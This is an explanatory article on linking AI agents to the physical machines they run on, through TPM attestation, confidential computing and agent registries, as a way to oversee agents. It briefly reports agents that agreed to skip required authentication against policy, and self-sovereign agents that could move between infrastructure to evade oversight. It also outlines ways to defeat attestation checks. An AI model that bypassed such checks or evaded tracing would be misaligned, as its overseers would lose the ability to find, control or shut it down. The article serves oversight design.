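# Linking AI agents to the hardware they run on

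## Why link an agent to a machine, and which machines it uses

Linking an AI agent to its hardware means keeping a record, which others can check, of the physical machines it runs on. Researchers and people drafting internet standards propose such records as another way to oversee agents that buy goods, send e-mail and run code, often without a person approving each step. Such an agent usually has a name and an account that somebody pays for, but an investigator cannot learn from these where the agent is currently running or which company could switch it off.

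An AI agent consists of a model and the software that lets the model pursue a task by using tools, accounts and files. The model is a trained neural network that only computes an output from text or images. The surrounding software, called the harness, calls the model in a loop, keeps a memory between calls and carries out the actions that the model's outputs specify. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "scaffolding" for much the same thing. Its example is AutoGPT, an early program that took a high-level goal from its user and repeatedly had a language model produce some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

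Several parties are involved in running an agent. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task. The model vendor runs the model and sells access to it through an account. The cloud provider owns the physical machines or rents them out. One company can fill more than one of these roles, as when a vendor runs its own agent in its own data centre, but often the parties don't know each other.

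### A purchasing agent and its machines

Suppose a manufacturer, the operator, sets up an agent to buy spare parts. The harness runs on a virtual machine that the manufacturer rents from a cloud provider. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and several can share one physical server. The model runs in a vendor's data centre. The agent visits suppliers' websites through a browser that another company runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the company creates for one session and then deletes.

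To make a purchase, the harness sends the vendor the shopping list and the history of earlier steps, under the manufacturer's account. Chips in the vendor's data centre compute a reply, such as an instruction to open a supplier's page and put forty filters in the basket. The harness passes the instruction to the browser company, whose sandbox loads the page and clicks. The sandbox returns the page's contents to the harness, which includes them in its next call to the model. The supplier sees only a visitor from the browser company's network address, not the rented virtual machine or the vendor's data centre.

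An agent runs on at least three machines, each with a different owner: the harness host, the inference host (the machine, usually with AI chips, that computes the model's outputs) and the machine that runs the browser. Stopping one has quite different effects from stopping another.

| Machine | Owner | Effect of stopping it | What can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness host | Cloud provider | The loop ends, and nothing calls the model or the browser any more | Orders already placed; a second copy of the harness, if the operator or a thief starts one elsewhere |
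| Inference host | Model vendor | The next call fails or goes to another server; other customers lose service too | The harness, which can try again or call a different vendor's model |
| Browser host | Browser company | The agent loses the web page it was using | The harness, which can open a new session or order by e-mail |

Shutting down the harness host comes closest to switching off an agent, because that machine runs the agent's loop and usually holds its memory. Shutting down an inference host is much less effective. A single copy of a large model may occupy a few dozen chips, according to a 2024 estimate, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how providers spread inference work across virtual machines and containers as demand changes. One chip may also process calls from unrelated agents in the same batch. If the vendor wants to cut off the manufacturer's agent, closing the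 account will work better than trying to find a machine to shut down.

This division of labour is common enough that some research assumes it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way of tracing agents to their owners, assumes that the vendor hosts and logs the model, while the harness and tools run on infrastructure that the operator controls and that neither the vendor nor the party doing the tracing can inspect. *Signals in the Noise* points out that an agent that calls a vendor's model needs only a consumer laptop and an internet connection. An agent that runs its own copy of a model needs enough computing power to run it.

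In that self-hosted case, the harness host and the inference host may be one computer, and there is no vendor to keep logs or close an account. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts freely downloadable models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so capable self-hosted agents are not unusual. An agent can also use more machines. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) lists the model, any adapter that modifies it, the tools and other agents in the same workflow as components that different suppliers may provide, and each may run on its own hardware.

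### Where the idea comes from

The proposal joins two lines of research, the first of which attaches names to agents. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note that a model's name covers millions of conversations, of which one may have gone wrong. They therefore assign IDs to instances, where an instance is roughly one chat session with a particular user and a particular history of interaction. The ID contains a unique string and attributes such as safety documentation, certificates or a list of past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which a regulator can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

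Older kinds of label don't identify an individual agent across services. A user account separates one customer's AI systems from another's, but not two agents of the same customer. An airline can't use an access token for a hotel-booking service to identify an agent. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that gathers shopping and media recommendations malfunctions and starts to spam forums and overload websites. A forum can revoke the agent's token and block its network address, but the agent then moves on to another service. If the agent had shown the same ID everywhere, the company running it would have received the complaints under that one ID and could have investigated and shut it down, though the authors concede that the company might also ignore them.

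A recipient can rely on such an ID only if it arrived unaltered, the claimed author issued it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the recipient trusts the author. Encryption in transit and digital signatures protect against tampering and forged authorship. It is harder to ensure that the ID belongs to the instance presenting it, because an attacker can attach a genuine ID to their own agent, which the paper calls instance spoofing. The paper does not address whether the recipient trusts the author.

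A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) placed IDs in a larger scheme that includes identity binding and certification. Identity binding means authenticating a legal person, such as an individual or a company, and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. The identity need not be public; an intermediary could hold it and release it on a lawful request. Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. As a cautionary precedent, the paper cites TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

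The other line of research concerns computing power, or "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control AI more effectively through chips than through data or algorithms, which people can easily copy. Large clusters are detectable because they fill data centres and draw megawatts of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has one can keep others from using it, by disconnecting it if necessary. Regulators can count chips, and very few companies can make advanced ones. Most of the paper is about the development of large models, but a short passage covers what happens after an incident. If investigators can attribute an output to a model, regulators could work with compute providers to shut the system down and find out who deployed it. The paper compares this to dealing with websites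 that sell illegal drugs, where the hosts often stay anonymous and shutting down the servers is the best measure available.

Linking an agent's name to the machine it runs on identifies something physical that a known company can switch off. Excludability still holds at this smaller scale, because a cloud provider can stop the manufacturer's virtual machine as easily as it can stop a training cluster. But detectability is lost. Sastry and colleagues call it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running individual copies of a model, since each copy needs relatively little compute, and they advise leaving small-scale computing out of such controls. A purchasing agent's harness needs even less compute and won't show up in satellite images or electricity bills, so somebody has to record the link when the agent starts and update it when the agent moves.

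This is also why the proposal differs from two better-known uses of hardware records, tracking exported chips and measuring training runs. Tracking exported chips shows who possesses each chip. The international registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss would log every transfer between producers, resellers and users to catch smuggling. Even a perfect record of every chip in the vendor's data centre would not help the supplier find the purchasing agent, whose harness may run on a server with no AI chip. Measuring training runs shows how much computation went into making a model. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and has since revoked, required companies to notify it before training runs above a certain size. But training is over long before an agent places an order. The supplier needs to know which machine was running the process when the order went out,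 and the process may be on a different machine an hour later.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues had already connected the two lines of work in 2024. They included the compute provider among the parties that an agent's documentation could name, and suggested that providers who notice a very large deployment of agents ask the customer for proof of identifiers or logs. A provider would not notice a single purchasing agent this way, but newer designs handle agents individually. In the IETF draft *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), which is not an adopted standard, registrars check a machine's attestation (a statement signed by a component such as a security chip that identifies the machine and the software loaded on it) and issue the agent ordinary login tokens. Agents without such hardware can still register, at a lower level of trust.

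*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a credential that combines an agent's key, attested hardware and a mandate signed by a human. The paper says that no known commercial product does the same. It also notes that an agent authentication document from an IETF working group does not bind an agent's keys to a device.

### The case in three premises

The argument for a hardware link rests on three claims, which are not equally secure.

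1. Someone must be able to find an agent that does harm.
2. Anyone can copy or drop a name that exists only in software.
3. Every agent needs a machine.

If all three are true, a record of the machine offers a way to the agent when its name is false or missing.

Few people dispute the need to find harmful agents. Bengio and colleagues note that after an incident, investigators have to determine which system was responsible and on whose authority it acted. They consider existing identity schemes too new to judge. Investigators traced the agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to OpenAI. An essay in AI Frontiers warns that later agents may be harder to trace, because an attacker may hide any connection to the agent, or an agent with no human behind it may establish itself on poorly monitored infrastructure.

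It is less clear that finding an agent has to involve hardware. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a purely legal and cryptographic method: an agent acts through a legal entity, called an "A-corp", and signs each action with a key. Investigators then follow the signature through a chain of delegated keys to the A-corp and the human behind it. This might be enough for the purchasing agent, since a supplier can refuse unsigned orders, but an agent that breaks into a network has no reason to sign anything. Identifying the responsible human also does not stop the program if that person is asleep, unwilling to act or no longer in control of it.

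Software names have two weaknesses. The first, which is easier to fix, is that they can be copied. If an agent identifies itself by a line of text, an attacker can type the same line. If it signs with a secret key, the attacker has to steal the key, which is feasible when the key sits in a file on disk. The second weakness is that even an unstolen key, according to *Binding Agent ID* (2025), guarantees neither who the operator is nor that the agent's code is intact. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an agent that presents valid identity documents while it runs a compromised model on infrastructure that someone has tampered with. Linking the agent to hardware is one way to address this second weakness. *Binding Agent ID* proposes another, which combines a biometric check on the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program ran.

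Dropping a name is harder to prevent, because an agent that shows no ID continues to run. Services could turn it away, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend that they keep admitting agents without IDs, at least while IDs are an experiment. An agent can also use a website through the pages meant for people, where nobody asks for an ID. A machine record could help trace an agent that shows no name, which a better naming system could not do. The manufacturer's agent may give the supplier no name, but the browser company could still identify the customer whose session it was, provided that it kept the log and that someone can make it check.

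The claim that every agent needs a machine is close to a physical truth. *The Agent Economy* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent cannot execute or persist without compute and energy. It then sketches a market in which agents bid for processing time and pay from their own digital wallets with what they have earned, with no human financial intermediary. An essay in Hyperdimensional reports on work by Song and co-authors on "self-sovereign" AI, whose defining features include the ability to pay for its own compute and to move its model and code between infrastructure providers. Such an agent always runs on some machine, but that machine may change from one day to the next, and its owner may not respond to inquiries. A record of the link is useful only if someone with the power to act knows the current machine and can reach its owner, which the agent's need for a machine does not guarantee.

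Each step in building a scheme tests one of these claims. Giving a machine an identity that others can check, and tying the agent's credential to it, tests the claim about names. The hardware adds nothing if a thief can copy that link, or the operator can drop it, as easily as a name. The claim about machines is tested when investigators look for the physical server behind a cloud service, when the agent moves, and when someone tries to stop the agent by stopping its hardware. Tracing a harmful act, and settling who keeps the records and who may act on them, show whether the record helps to find an agent at all. The question of who keeps and acts on the records has reached the US Congress, where two members want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order AI shutdowns, DW reported in July 2026. A trial of the complete scheme, with people trying to beat it, tests all three claims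 at once.

### Why it can only be an added layer

A machine record identifies only the machine, which can run many agents. The server that hosts the manufacturer's virtual machine may also serve a dozen other customers, and the manufacturer may run its purchasing agent alongside one that answers e-mail. Without an agent identifier, the cloud provider could stop one agent only by stopping everything on the virtual machine or the server. Agents also come and go faster than hardware, and a server's serial number cannot bind them to the people or organisations they act for. *AI Identity* (2026) describes agents as ephemeral, replaceable workloads and concludes that authentication has to provide that binding.

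A machine record also contains no judgement of the agent's conduct. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a governing body signs a licence for a limited amount of compute, and the hardware enforces the limit. Even with that control, attestation can only establish that a particular model used a particular amount of compute inside a sandbox. Whoever monitors the agent's actions must judge whether the result was harmful. Access limits serve a different purpose and apply before the agent acts. A spending cap can stop the purchasing agent from ordering four thousand filters, while a machine record helps to find the agent after it has ordered them.

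The layer also carries a surveillance risk. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that a handful of companies dominate the market for computing power, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. That is a reason to ask what the record adds in each setting before requiring it everywhere, since an agent that looks up train times, for example, hardly needs one.

Linking an agent to a machine can add a safeguard that fails for different reasons from the others. Bengio and colleagues list hardware among the places to monitor AI systems, along with inputs, internal computations and outputs. They describe layering imperfect safeguards so that one may hold when another fails, but also report that attackers have beaten several layers by preparing a separate attack for each. If a thief steals the purchasing agent's name and orders goods with it, the name leads to the manufacturer,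 which is innocent. A machine record could show that the order came from a server the manufacturer never rented, but only if the thief could not alter that record too. If the manufacturer keeps the agent's key and the only copy of the machine record on the same virtual machine, someone who breaks into that machine can defeat both safeguards.

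## Giving a machine an identity that others can check

A thief who can rewrite the machine record gains as much as one who can copy the agent's name, so a machine needs an identity that its own software cannot change. Most computer identifiers don't meet this condition. A server leaves the factory with a serial number and a MAC address, which identifies its network port on the local network. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes standards for security chips, reports in its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) that on many devices these are just numbers in flash memory, which a user or an intruder can change or copy to another device. Anyone who requests the number over a network receives whatever the device's software sends. Internet addresses don't reliably identify a machine either, because they depend on where it connects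 and who relays its traffic. In the purchasing example, the supplier saw only the browser company's address.

A fingerprint of the software has a similar weakness. The usual fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly write a malicious program with the same hash as the original, but a malicious program can send the original's hash, which anyone can compute, instead of its own.

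These identifiers fail because the software under suspicion reports them itself. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the internet engineers' reference model for such checks, therefore separates the part of a machine that collects and signs information from the part that the information describes. The signing part has to be isolated well enough that the rest of the machine cannot forge evidence about itself.

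### Roots of trust

The isolated part is the root of trust. It holds a private key in protected hardware, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check signatures that only the private key can produce. To test a device, a challenger sends it a random number, the device signs the number, and the challenger checks the signature using the public key in the certificate. An impostor who has copied the device's serial number fails this test because they don't have the private key.

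One standard form of certificate, the DevID, is a cryptographic version of the serial-number plate on a machine's case. It usually contains the model name, serial number and public key, all signed by the manufacturer. The owner can add a second certificate that names the machine in the owner's inventory, like an asset tag.

The most widely known root of trust is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a small security processor. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2022) explains where a TPM gets its identity. This draft has since been replaced by later versions, including version 2.7 in March 2026. Each TPM has its own seed, a large random value that either the chip generates or the manufacturer generates and injects. The seed must never leave the chip, and a readable flag shows which method the manufacturer used. The TPM derives an "endorsement key" from the seed. The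 same seed and settings always give the same key, so the chip can recreate it when needed. The manufacturer of the TPM or of the computer usually issues a certificate for this key.

A key alone can show which chip is answering, but not what software the machine has loaded. Showing what software is loaded requires trusted code to take the first measurement, protected storage for the results and a protected key to sign them. A TPM supplies the storage and the key, but, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it depends on another component to collect the measurements. If the code that takes the first measurement is corrupt, all later measurements are suspect, even if the TPM works correctly.

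### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer in the purchasing example moves the harness to its own server, which has a TPM, and a verifier that the supplier trusts wants to check that server. Much of the work happens as the server starts, before the verifier sends a request. Before running the boot loader, the trusted code computes its hash and passes the hash to the TPM. The boot loader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can then measure the harness.

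The TPM does not store these hashes side by side. It adds each one to a register that software can extend but cannot simply overwrite. If *R* is the register's present content and *m* is the new measurement, the new content is

*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *m*)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. A 256-bit register can thus represent any number of measurements, in order, since measuring A and then B gives a different result from B and then A. A malicious program that starts late can add further measurements but can't remove the one that recorded it. To do that it would have to find an *m* that turns the present content into the value it wants, which is computationally infeasible. The machine also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements, with notes such as the boot loader's version. The log needs no protection of its own, because the verifier can recompute the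 register from it and will notice any change.

The exchange with the verifier then runs as follows.

1. The verifier opens an encrypted connection, and the server proves its identity by signing with its identity key. This keeps another machine from taking the server's place.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a large random number that it has not used before. Without the nonce, an intruder could record a good answer on Monday, alter the software and send the same answer again on Friday.
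3. The TPM signs the nonce and the register contents with an attestation key. The TPM does not let this key sign imitation attestations that software has composed outside the chip, so a corrupt operating system can't obtain a signature on values it has made up.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to a manufacturer's key that it already holds. A forger can write software that behaves like a TPM and generate keys for it, but cannot get the manufacturer's signature on them.
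5. The verifier recomputes the register from the log and compares the hashes with reference values, which the software's publisher has signed. This exposes altered or outdated software on a genuine machine.

A compromised server could still try to forward the nonce to a healthy server and return that server's answer. The verifier must therefore confirm that the identity key from the first step and the attestation key from the third belong to the same device. Whoever certifies an attestation key can use the endorsement key's certificate as evidence that both keys are in one TPM.

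The nonce shows only that the chip signed after the nonce existed. Birkholz and colleagues note that the verifier can't tell from the nonce how long before the signature the measurements were made. A server that has run for ninety days returns ninety-day-old start-up measurements under a fresh signature, and these may not reveal an intruder who broke in on day forty. Linux can extend the record to files it loads later, so less goes unmeasured. But an agent's memory and working files change all the time, so nobody can publish reference values for them in advance.

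The supplier doesn't need to be able to read this evidence. It can forward the evidence to the verifier and wait for an answer, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer's background check. Alternatively, the server can send its evidence to the verifier first and receive a signed result that it can show to many suppliers, like a passport. Reusing a result saves effort, but the result can become outdated, so a supplier who wants a recent one has to know when the verifier checked the machine. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (draft, May 2026) offers two ways to handle this. The service that relies on the result can create the nonce and give it to the verifier, or the verifier can copy the nonce from the evidence into its result for the service to check.

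### What each kind of device identifies

A TPM's endorsement certificate identifies the TPM but not the server that contains it. If the TPM is a separate chip, the verifier needs another document to link it to the server. The Trusted Computing Group defines one, called the platform certificate. It contains the TPM's endorsement key and can list the server's maker, model, serial number and component parts. The board maker, the system builder and the reseller can each add a signed supplement describing what they changed. A verifier can check some entries, such as the serial number, against the machine itself, but has to trust the signer for others, such as a security certification.

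On servers, the 2022 profile requires a permanent seed because the machine's identity depends on it. On other platforms, the maker may allow the seed to be replaced, for example when someone refurbishes a computer or after a serious firmware flaw. A new seed makes the old endorsement keys impossible to recreate and invalidates their certificates, so a refurbished laptop can appear to be a new machine. To protect privacy, the profile also discourages makers from letting personal devices, such as laptops and phones, sign with their endorsement keys, since anyone who saw the signatures could track the device and its owner. A harness may well run on such a laptop, and the standards are meant to prevent anyone from identifying it without its owner's consent.

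TPM standards changed in 2026 to prepare for quantum computers, which could one day break the signatures now in use. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced version 1.85 of the TPM specification, which adds quantum-resistant algorithms for endorsement and attestation keys. Version 1.07 of the group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* specifies which of the new endorsement certificates a personal computer's TPM must have. These documents set requirements for new chips and don't change those already in service. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* describes two labels for buyers, one for TPMs that meet the new profile and one for those that can be upgraded to meet it. The labels matter for a server whose identity is meant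 to last as long as the server does, because that identity is secure only while its signature algorithm is.

Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) are processor features for running confidential virtual machines, whose memory the cloud provider cannot read. An attestation from such a processor covers both the software the virtual machine started with and the processor that protects it. The software measurement is a hash, which cannot serve as a unique or lasting identity because virtual machines started from the same image give the same hash and each exists only until somebody deletes it. A verifier therefore has to check the processor's own key and certificate. Some attestation schemes use Direct Anonymous Attestation, which deliberately shows only that a device belongs to a large set of genuine ones. That protects privacy but is useless for finding one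 server, so a tracing scheme has to require an identifier for the individual chip and make sure that the cloud provider does not withhold it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares these processors as tools for overseeing the training of large models. It rates TDX as useful because TDX could isolate a whole training machine, SEV-SNP as less useful because its attestation mainly covers the CPU, and CCA as suited mainly to devices outside data centres. This ranking may not hold for agents, because a harness is ordinary software that runs on a CPU, and attestation of the CPU side covers the harness host.

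AI chips have begun to carry device keys too. Nvidia's H100 has keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation reports that a protected environment on the CPU checks. A fused key lasts as long as the chip and identifies it uniquely if the maker gives each chip its own key. Ansari, citing earlier work, writes that this protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips but that Nvidia had indicated its next generation would support them, so this limit may not apply to newer hardware. The limit matters for an inference host that runs a large model, but not for a harness that uses no AI chip.

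| Device | What the attestation identifies | Unique and lasting? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | The TPM, and through a platform certificate the computer around it | Unique seed; permanent on servers, replaceable on some other machines | Long established; quantum-resistant keys now in the specification |
| Processor for confidential virtual machines (TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA) | A virtual machine's starting software and the processor beneath it | The virtual machine is temporary; the processor can be singled out only if the attestation includes an identifier for that chip | TDX and SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines; Ansari sees CCA mainly as an option for edge devices |
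| AI chip with a fused key (Nvidia H100) | The AI chip and its firmware | As lasting as the chip; unique if each chip has its own key | Available on the H100; coverage of jobs over many chips depends on the generation |

A single server may contain all of these, along with disk and network controllers that have their own small roots of trust. Birkholz and colleagues treat such a machine as a composite device, in which one component collects evidence from the others and sends it on with a description of how they fit together. A verifier that has checked only the AI chip has no evidence about the CPU next to it, which may be running an agent's loop.

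### Limits of attestation as evidence

Every chain of certificates ends at a key the verifier has chosen to trust, normally the manufacturer's. If a manufacturer signed a certificate for a key that existed only in a file, the verifier would accept a machine that did not exist. Honest manufacturers can also make mistakes. When a factory generates keys outside the device and copies them in, the keys must be unencrypted at some point, and only a locked building may protect them then. Generating the key inside the chip avoids this, but an attacker could still slip their own public key into the batch the factory sends for signing.

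Buyers can reduce their dependence on the manufacturer. A verifier can keep a list of particular devices, or accept only certificates issued by the machines' owner. The Open Compute Project describes another method in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. One of its identity keys depends on both the chip's factory secret and random data that the data centre's operator can burn into the chip on arrival, so a thief who extracted only the factory secret in the supply chain can't reproduce the key. These methods work well for a company protecting itself, but they are weaker as oversight because they move trust to the machines' owner, whom an investigator may have reason to doubt.

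A leaked key does more damage than a false serial number, since the verifier has good reason to trust anything signed with the key. Anyone with a copy can impersonate the device from any computer and sign any measurements they choose. Some roots of trust protect the key better than others. A TPM uses hardware to isolate its key from the rest of the machine, whereas DICE, a cheaper design for small devices, relies on the device's software to keep the key from leaking. A flaw in the TPM's firmware can also undermine its keys, and the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware* gives verifiers a way to learn the firmware version before they trust a key.

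Researchers have published attacks that weaken some of these protections when the attacker has physical access to the machine. The Trusted Computing Group, whose members include chip makers, recommends considering such attacks when choosing between separate and built-in TPMs, and says that extra manufacturing steps can make separate chips harder to probe. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists robust tamper resistance as an open problem, especially against states. Physical access makes agent oversight particularly difficult because the operator under investigation may have the machine, whereas a stolen credential on a well-guarded cloud server is easier to deal with.

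Machines without a root of trust can't provide this kind of evidence. Developers test with software that imitates a TPM, but anyone who controls the computer can read its keys. A service can still admit these machines at a lower level of trust, as the *Agent Identity Registry* draft does. Rejecting them would exclude honest operators with old equipment, and malicious operators could get around the restriction by renting newer machines.

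A machine can also pass attestation and still be the wrong one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. A check that a laptop is genuine and runs approved software would admit every such laptop from the same maker. Likewise, the manufacturer's buying department has to register the key of the particular server its agent runs on, because thousands of other servers of that model would pass the same test.

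An attestation also does not show where the machine is. The certificate can include a model and serial number, but the server would give the same response from Frankfurt or Singapore. Researchers propose checking location separately, by having trusted servers at known places challenge the chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant but cannot make it look nearer. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. The method can only place the chip within a circle on a map, and it depends on the chip's key remaining secret, because an accomplice with a copy of the key could reply from inside the circle.

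## Tying an agent's credentials to a machine

A verifier can identify a server without being able to tell which of its agents sent a request. In the purchasing example, the supplier can't tell whether an order came from the purchasing agent, the e-mail agent on the same server or an impostor elsewhere. To tell them apart, the supplier needs a binding, which is a checkable link between the machine and the agent's credential (the key or token the agent uses to prove its identity to a service). Designers usually make this link by creating the agent's signing key inside the machine's root of trust, so that anyone signing as the agent has to use that machine.

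### From a key to a signed order

Suppose the harness is still on the manufacturer's own server, which has a TPM. Binding the agent to this server takes five steps.

1. The manufacturer chooses which of the agent's machines to bind, in this case the harness host.
2. The server's TPM creates a signing key for the agent and marks it as a key that may never leave the chip.
3. A verifier checks the server's attestation and confirms that the new key is in the same TPM.
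4. An issuer gives the agent a credential that contains the agent's identifier, the public half of the signing key and a reference to the machine.
5. For each request, the harness asks the TPM for a signature, which the supplier checks with the public key in the credential.

A dishonest operator could try to present a real server's certificates at the third step along with a key that exists only in a file. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), the newest version of the IETF registry draft mentioned earlier, describes a way to prevent this. The issuer, which Drake calls a registrar, encrypts a random secret with the endorsement key in the chip maker's certificate. Only the TPM with the private half of that key can decrypt the secret, and it never passes the secret to the server's software.

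The registrar then sends the TPM two commands, each with a key template. The first makes the TPM regenerate its endorsement key from its seed, and the second makes it create the agent's signing key. Each reply includes an authentication code that only a chip with the secret can compute. If both codes are correct and the regenerated key matches the certificate, the certified chip must have created the signing key. A signature from the new key would not prove this, because a key stored in a file can also be used to sign.

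The credential is a short-lived token, and Drake suggests five minutes as a starting point. An ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who copies it. Drake forbids such tokens and requires services to check that whoever presents a token can also sign with the matching key, so a thief who copies the token from the harness's logs can't use it from another machine. When the harness signs a request, the signature covers the full web address, the token, a hash of the order's contents, the time and a nonce. Someone who intercepts the order can't change forty filters to four thousand, because the contents would no longer match the signed hash. They also can't send the order twice, because the supplier rejects a repeated nonce and, by default, any signature more than about a minute old.

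The purchasing agent's browser complicates the last step because the supplier's connection ends at the browser company's sandbox, while the agent's key is on a server elsewhere. Either the browser would have to send each order back to the harness for signing, or the supplier would have to offer an interface that the harness can call directly. If the agent clicks through pages meant for people, the supplier receives no signature.

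Fixed code in the harness, rather than the model, should also decide when to sign and what to check. *Who Governs the Machine?* reports an evaluation by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, although their policy required it. The evaluators attributed this to the language models treating the policy as negotiable.

### The purchasing agent's record

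A full record for the purchasing agent might look like the one below. It combines the registry entry and token from Drake's draft with software, model and tool fields from other designs. The values are illustrative, and the identifier is one Drake reserves for documentation.

| Field | Value | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg | That two requests come from the same agent, even after it changes servers |
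| Operator | The manufacturer's registered company name | Who answers for the agent |
| Bound machine | Harness host, server 14 in the manufacturer's inventory | Where to look for the harness |
| Machine fingerprint | Hash of the TPM's public endorsement key | Which individual TPM the record refers to |
| Signing key | Public half of the key from step 2 | Whether this TPM signed a request |
| Assurance tier | "Sovereign": a physical TPM with the chip maker's certificate | How hard the key is to copy |
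| Software measurements | Hashes of the boot loader, operating system and harness | Whether the server started with approved software |
| Model | Vendor, model name and version | Which model the operator declared |
| Tools and instructions | Hashes of the tool list and the agent's standing instructions | Whether either has changed since approval |
| Last check | 2 November 2026, 09:14 | How recent the evidence is |
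| Token expiry | 2 November 2026, 09:19 | When the agent must prove control of its key again |
| Status | Active | Whether the operator has retired the agent |

These entries rest on different evidence. The chip and its certificate support the fingerprint and the signing key. The registrar vouches for the company name if it has checked that name. The model entry is only the operator's declaration unless somebody verifies it.

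No single party needs to hold the whole record. Drake keeps operators' contact details, agents' capabilities and their roles out of the central registry, though a registrar may hold them separately. Public lookups never return the machine fingerprint, because outsiders could use it to connect records about the same machine. The supplier sees little more than the identifier, issuer, tier, key and expiry time, which are enough to recognise the agent and reject a forged order. The supplier can learn which server signed the order only with help from the registrar or the registry, and then from the manufacturer, whose inventory lists the location of server 14.

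### Binding the harness host, the inference host or both

For the purchasing agent, the harness host is the best machine to bind because it runs the agent's loop, which is why it is the best one to switch off. The manufacturer can also set up the binding without the model vendor's help. But the binding provides no evidence about the model. If the manufacturer switched to another vendor's model, the signatures on its orders would look the same.

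If the harness runs on a rented virtual machine, its key will probably be in a virtual TPM. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a virtual TPM as an isolated logical TPM that each virtual machine receives. The binding then identifies the virtual machine, and somebody still has to find the physical server it runs on.

Tying an agent's credentials to the machine that runs its model is rarely practical when a vendor hosts the model. Successive calls may go to different servers, so a credential tied to one server could fail on the next call, and only the vendor could register its machines. This approach makes more sense for a self-hosted agent, whose operator controls the AI chips.

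*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes Omega, a research prototype that covers both the harness and the model. Its core, the Trusted Agent Platform, runs the model and many agents in one confidential virtual machine. The model uses an Nvidia H100 chip in a mode that protects the chip's memory from the cloud provider. The agents share a virtual machine, although separate ones would be simpler, because the AMD technology in the prototype allows only about 500 of these machines on a server, and each took around 18 seconds to start. The platform separates its own software from the agents through privilege levels that the processor enforces, so a compromised agent can't rewrite the policies that restrict it. A small monitor has the highest level, the software that schedules agents and applies policies has the next, and the agents and the model service have the lowest.

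Attesting the whole system again for every new agent would be slow, so the platform measures the fixed parts, such as the processor and the platform's own software, once and reuses the result. Each new report then covers only what differs between agents. According to *Who Governs the Machine?*, this "differential attestation" combines the measurements of everything that shapes an agent, including parts from different suppliers, into a single attested identity. The platform also logs every action with the agent's identity, the input and the policy that applied.

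This gives much stronger evidence than a key in the harness host, but under narrower conditions. The vendor would have to let its model run on the platform. The design assumes that measured components are trustworthy, and it doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. An operator who owns the server is well placed to try both.

### One identity per device

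Binding an agent to hardware can also limit how many identities an operator creates. An agent whose name exists only in software can return under a new name after a service bans it. One operator can also pose as a thousand customers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In the top two of Drake's five assurance tiers, each physical security device can only ever support one identity.

| Tier | Where the key is | What another identity requires | What the key identifies |
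|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Physical TPM | Another certified TPM | A TPM, and through further records its computer |
| Portable | Smart card or security token | Another card or token | A token, which can move between computers |
| Enclave | Protected area of a processor | Often just another key | A key, not necessarily a device |
| Virtual | Virtual TPM or cloud key service | Another virtual key from the cloud provider | A virtual key |
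| Declared | Ordinary software | Another software key | A key that anyone with the file can copy |

The rule depends on an exact definition of a device. A TPM often has several certified endorsement keys, for different algorithms, and a registrar that accepted any of them would let one chip support several identities. Drake therefore accepts only one standard key, which the TPM derives from its seed. Every registrar computes the same fingerprint from that key and checks the fingerprint against one central index, because separate indexes would let an operator register the same chip once in each.

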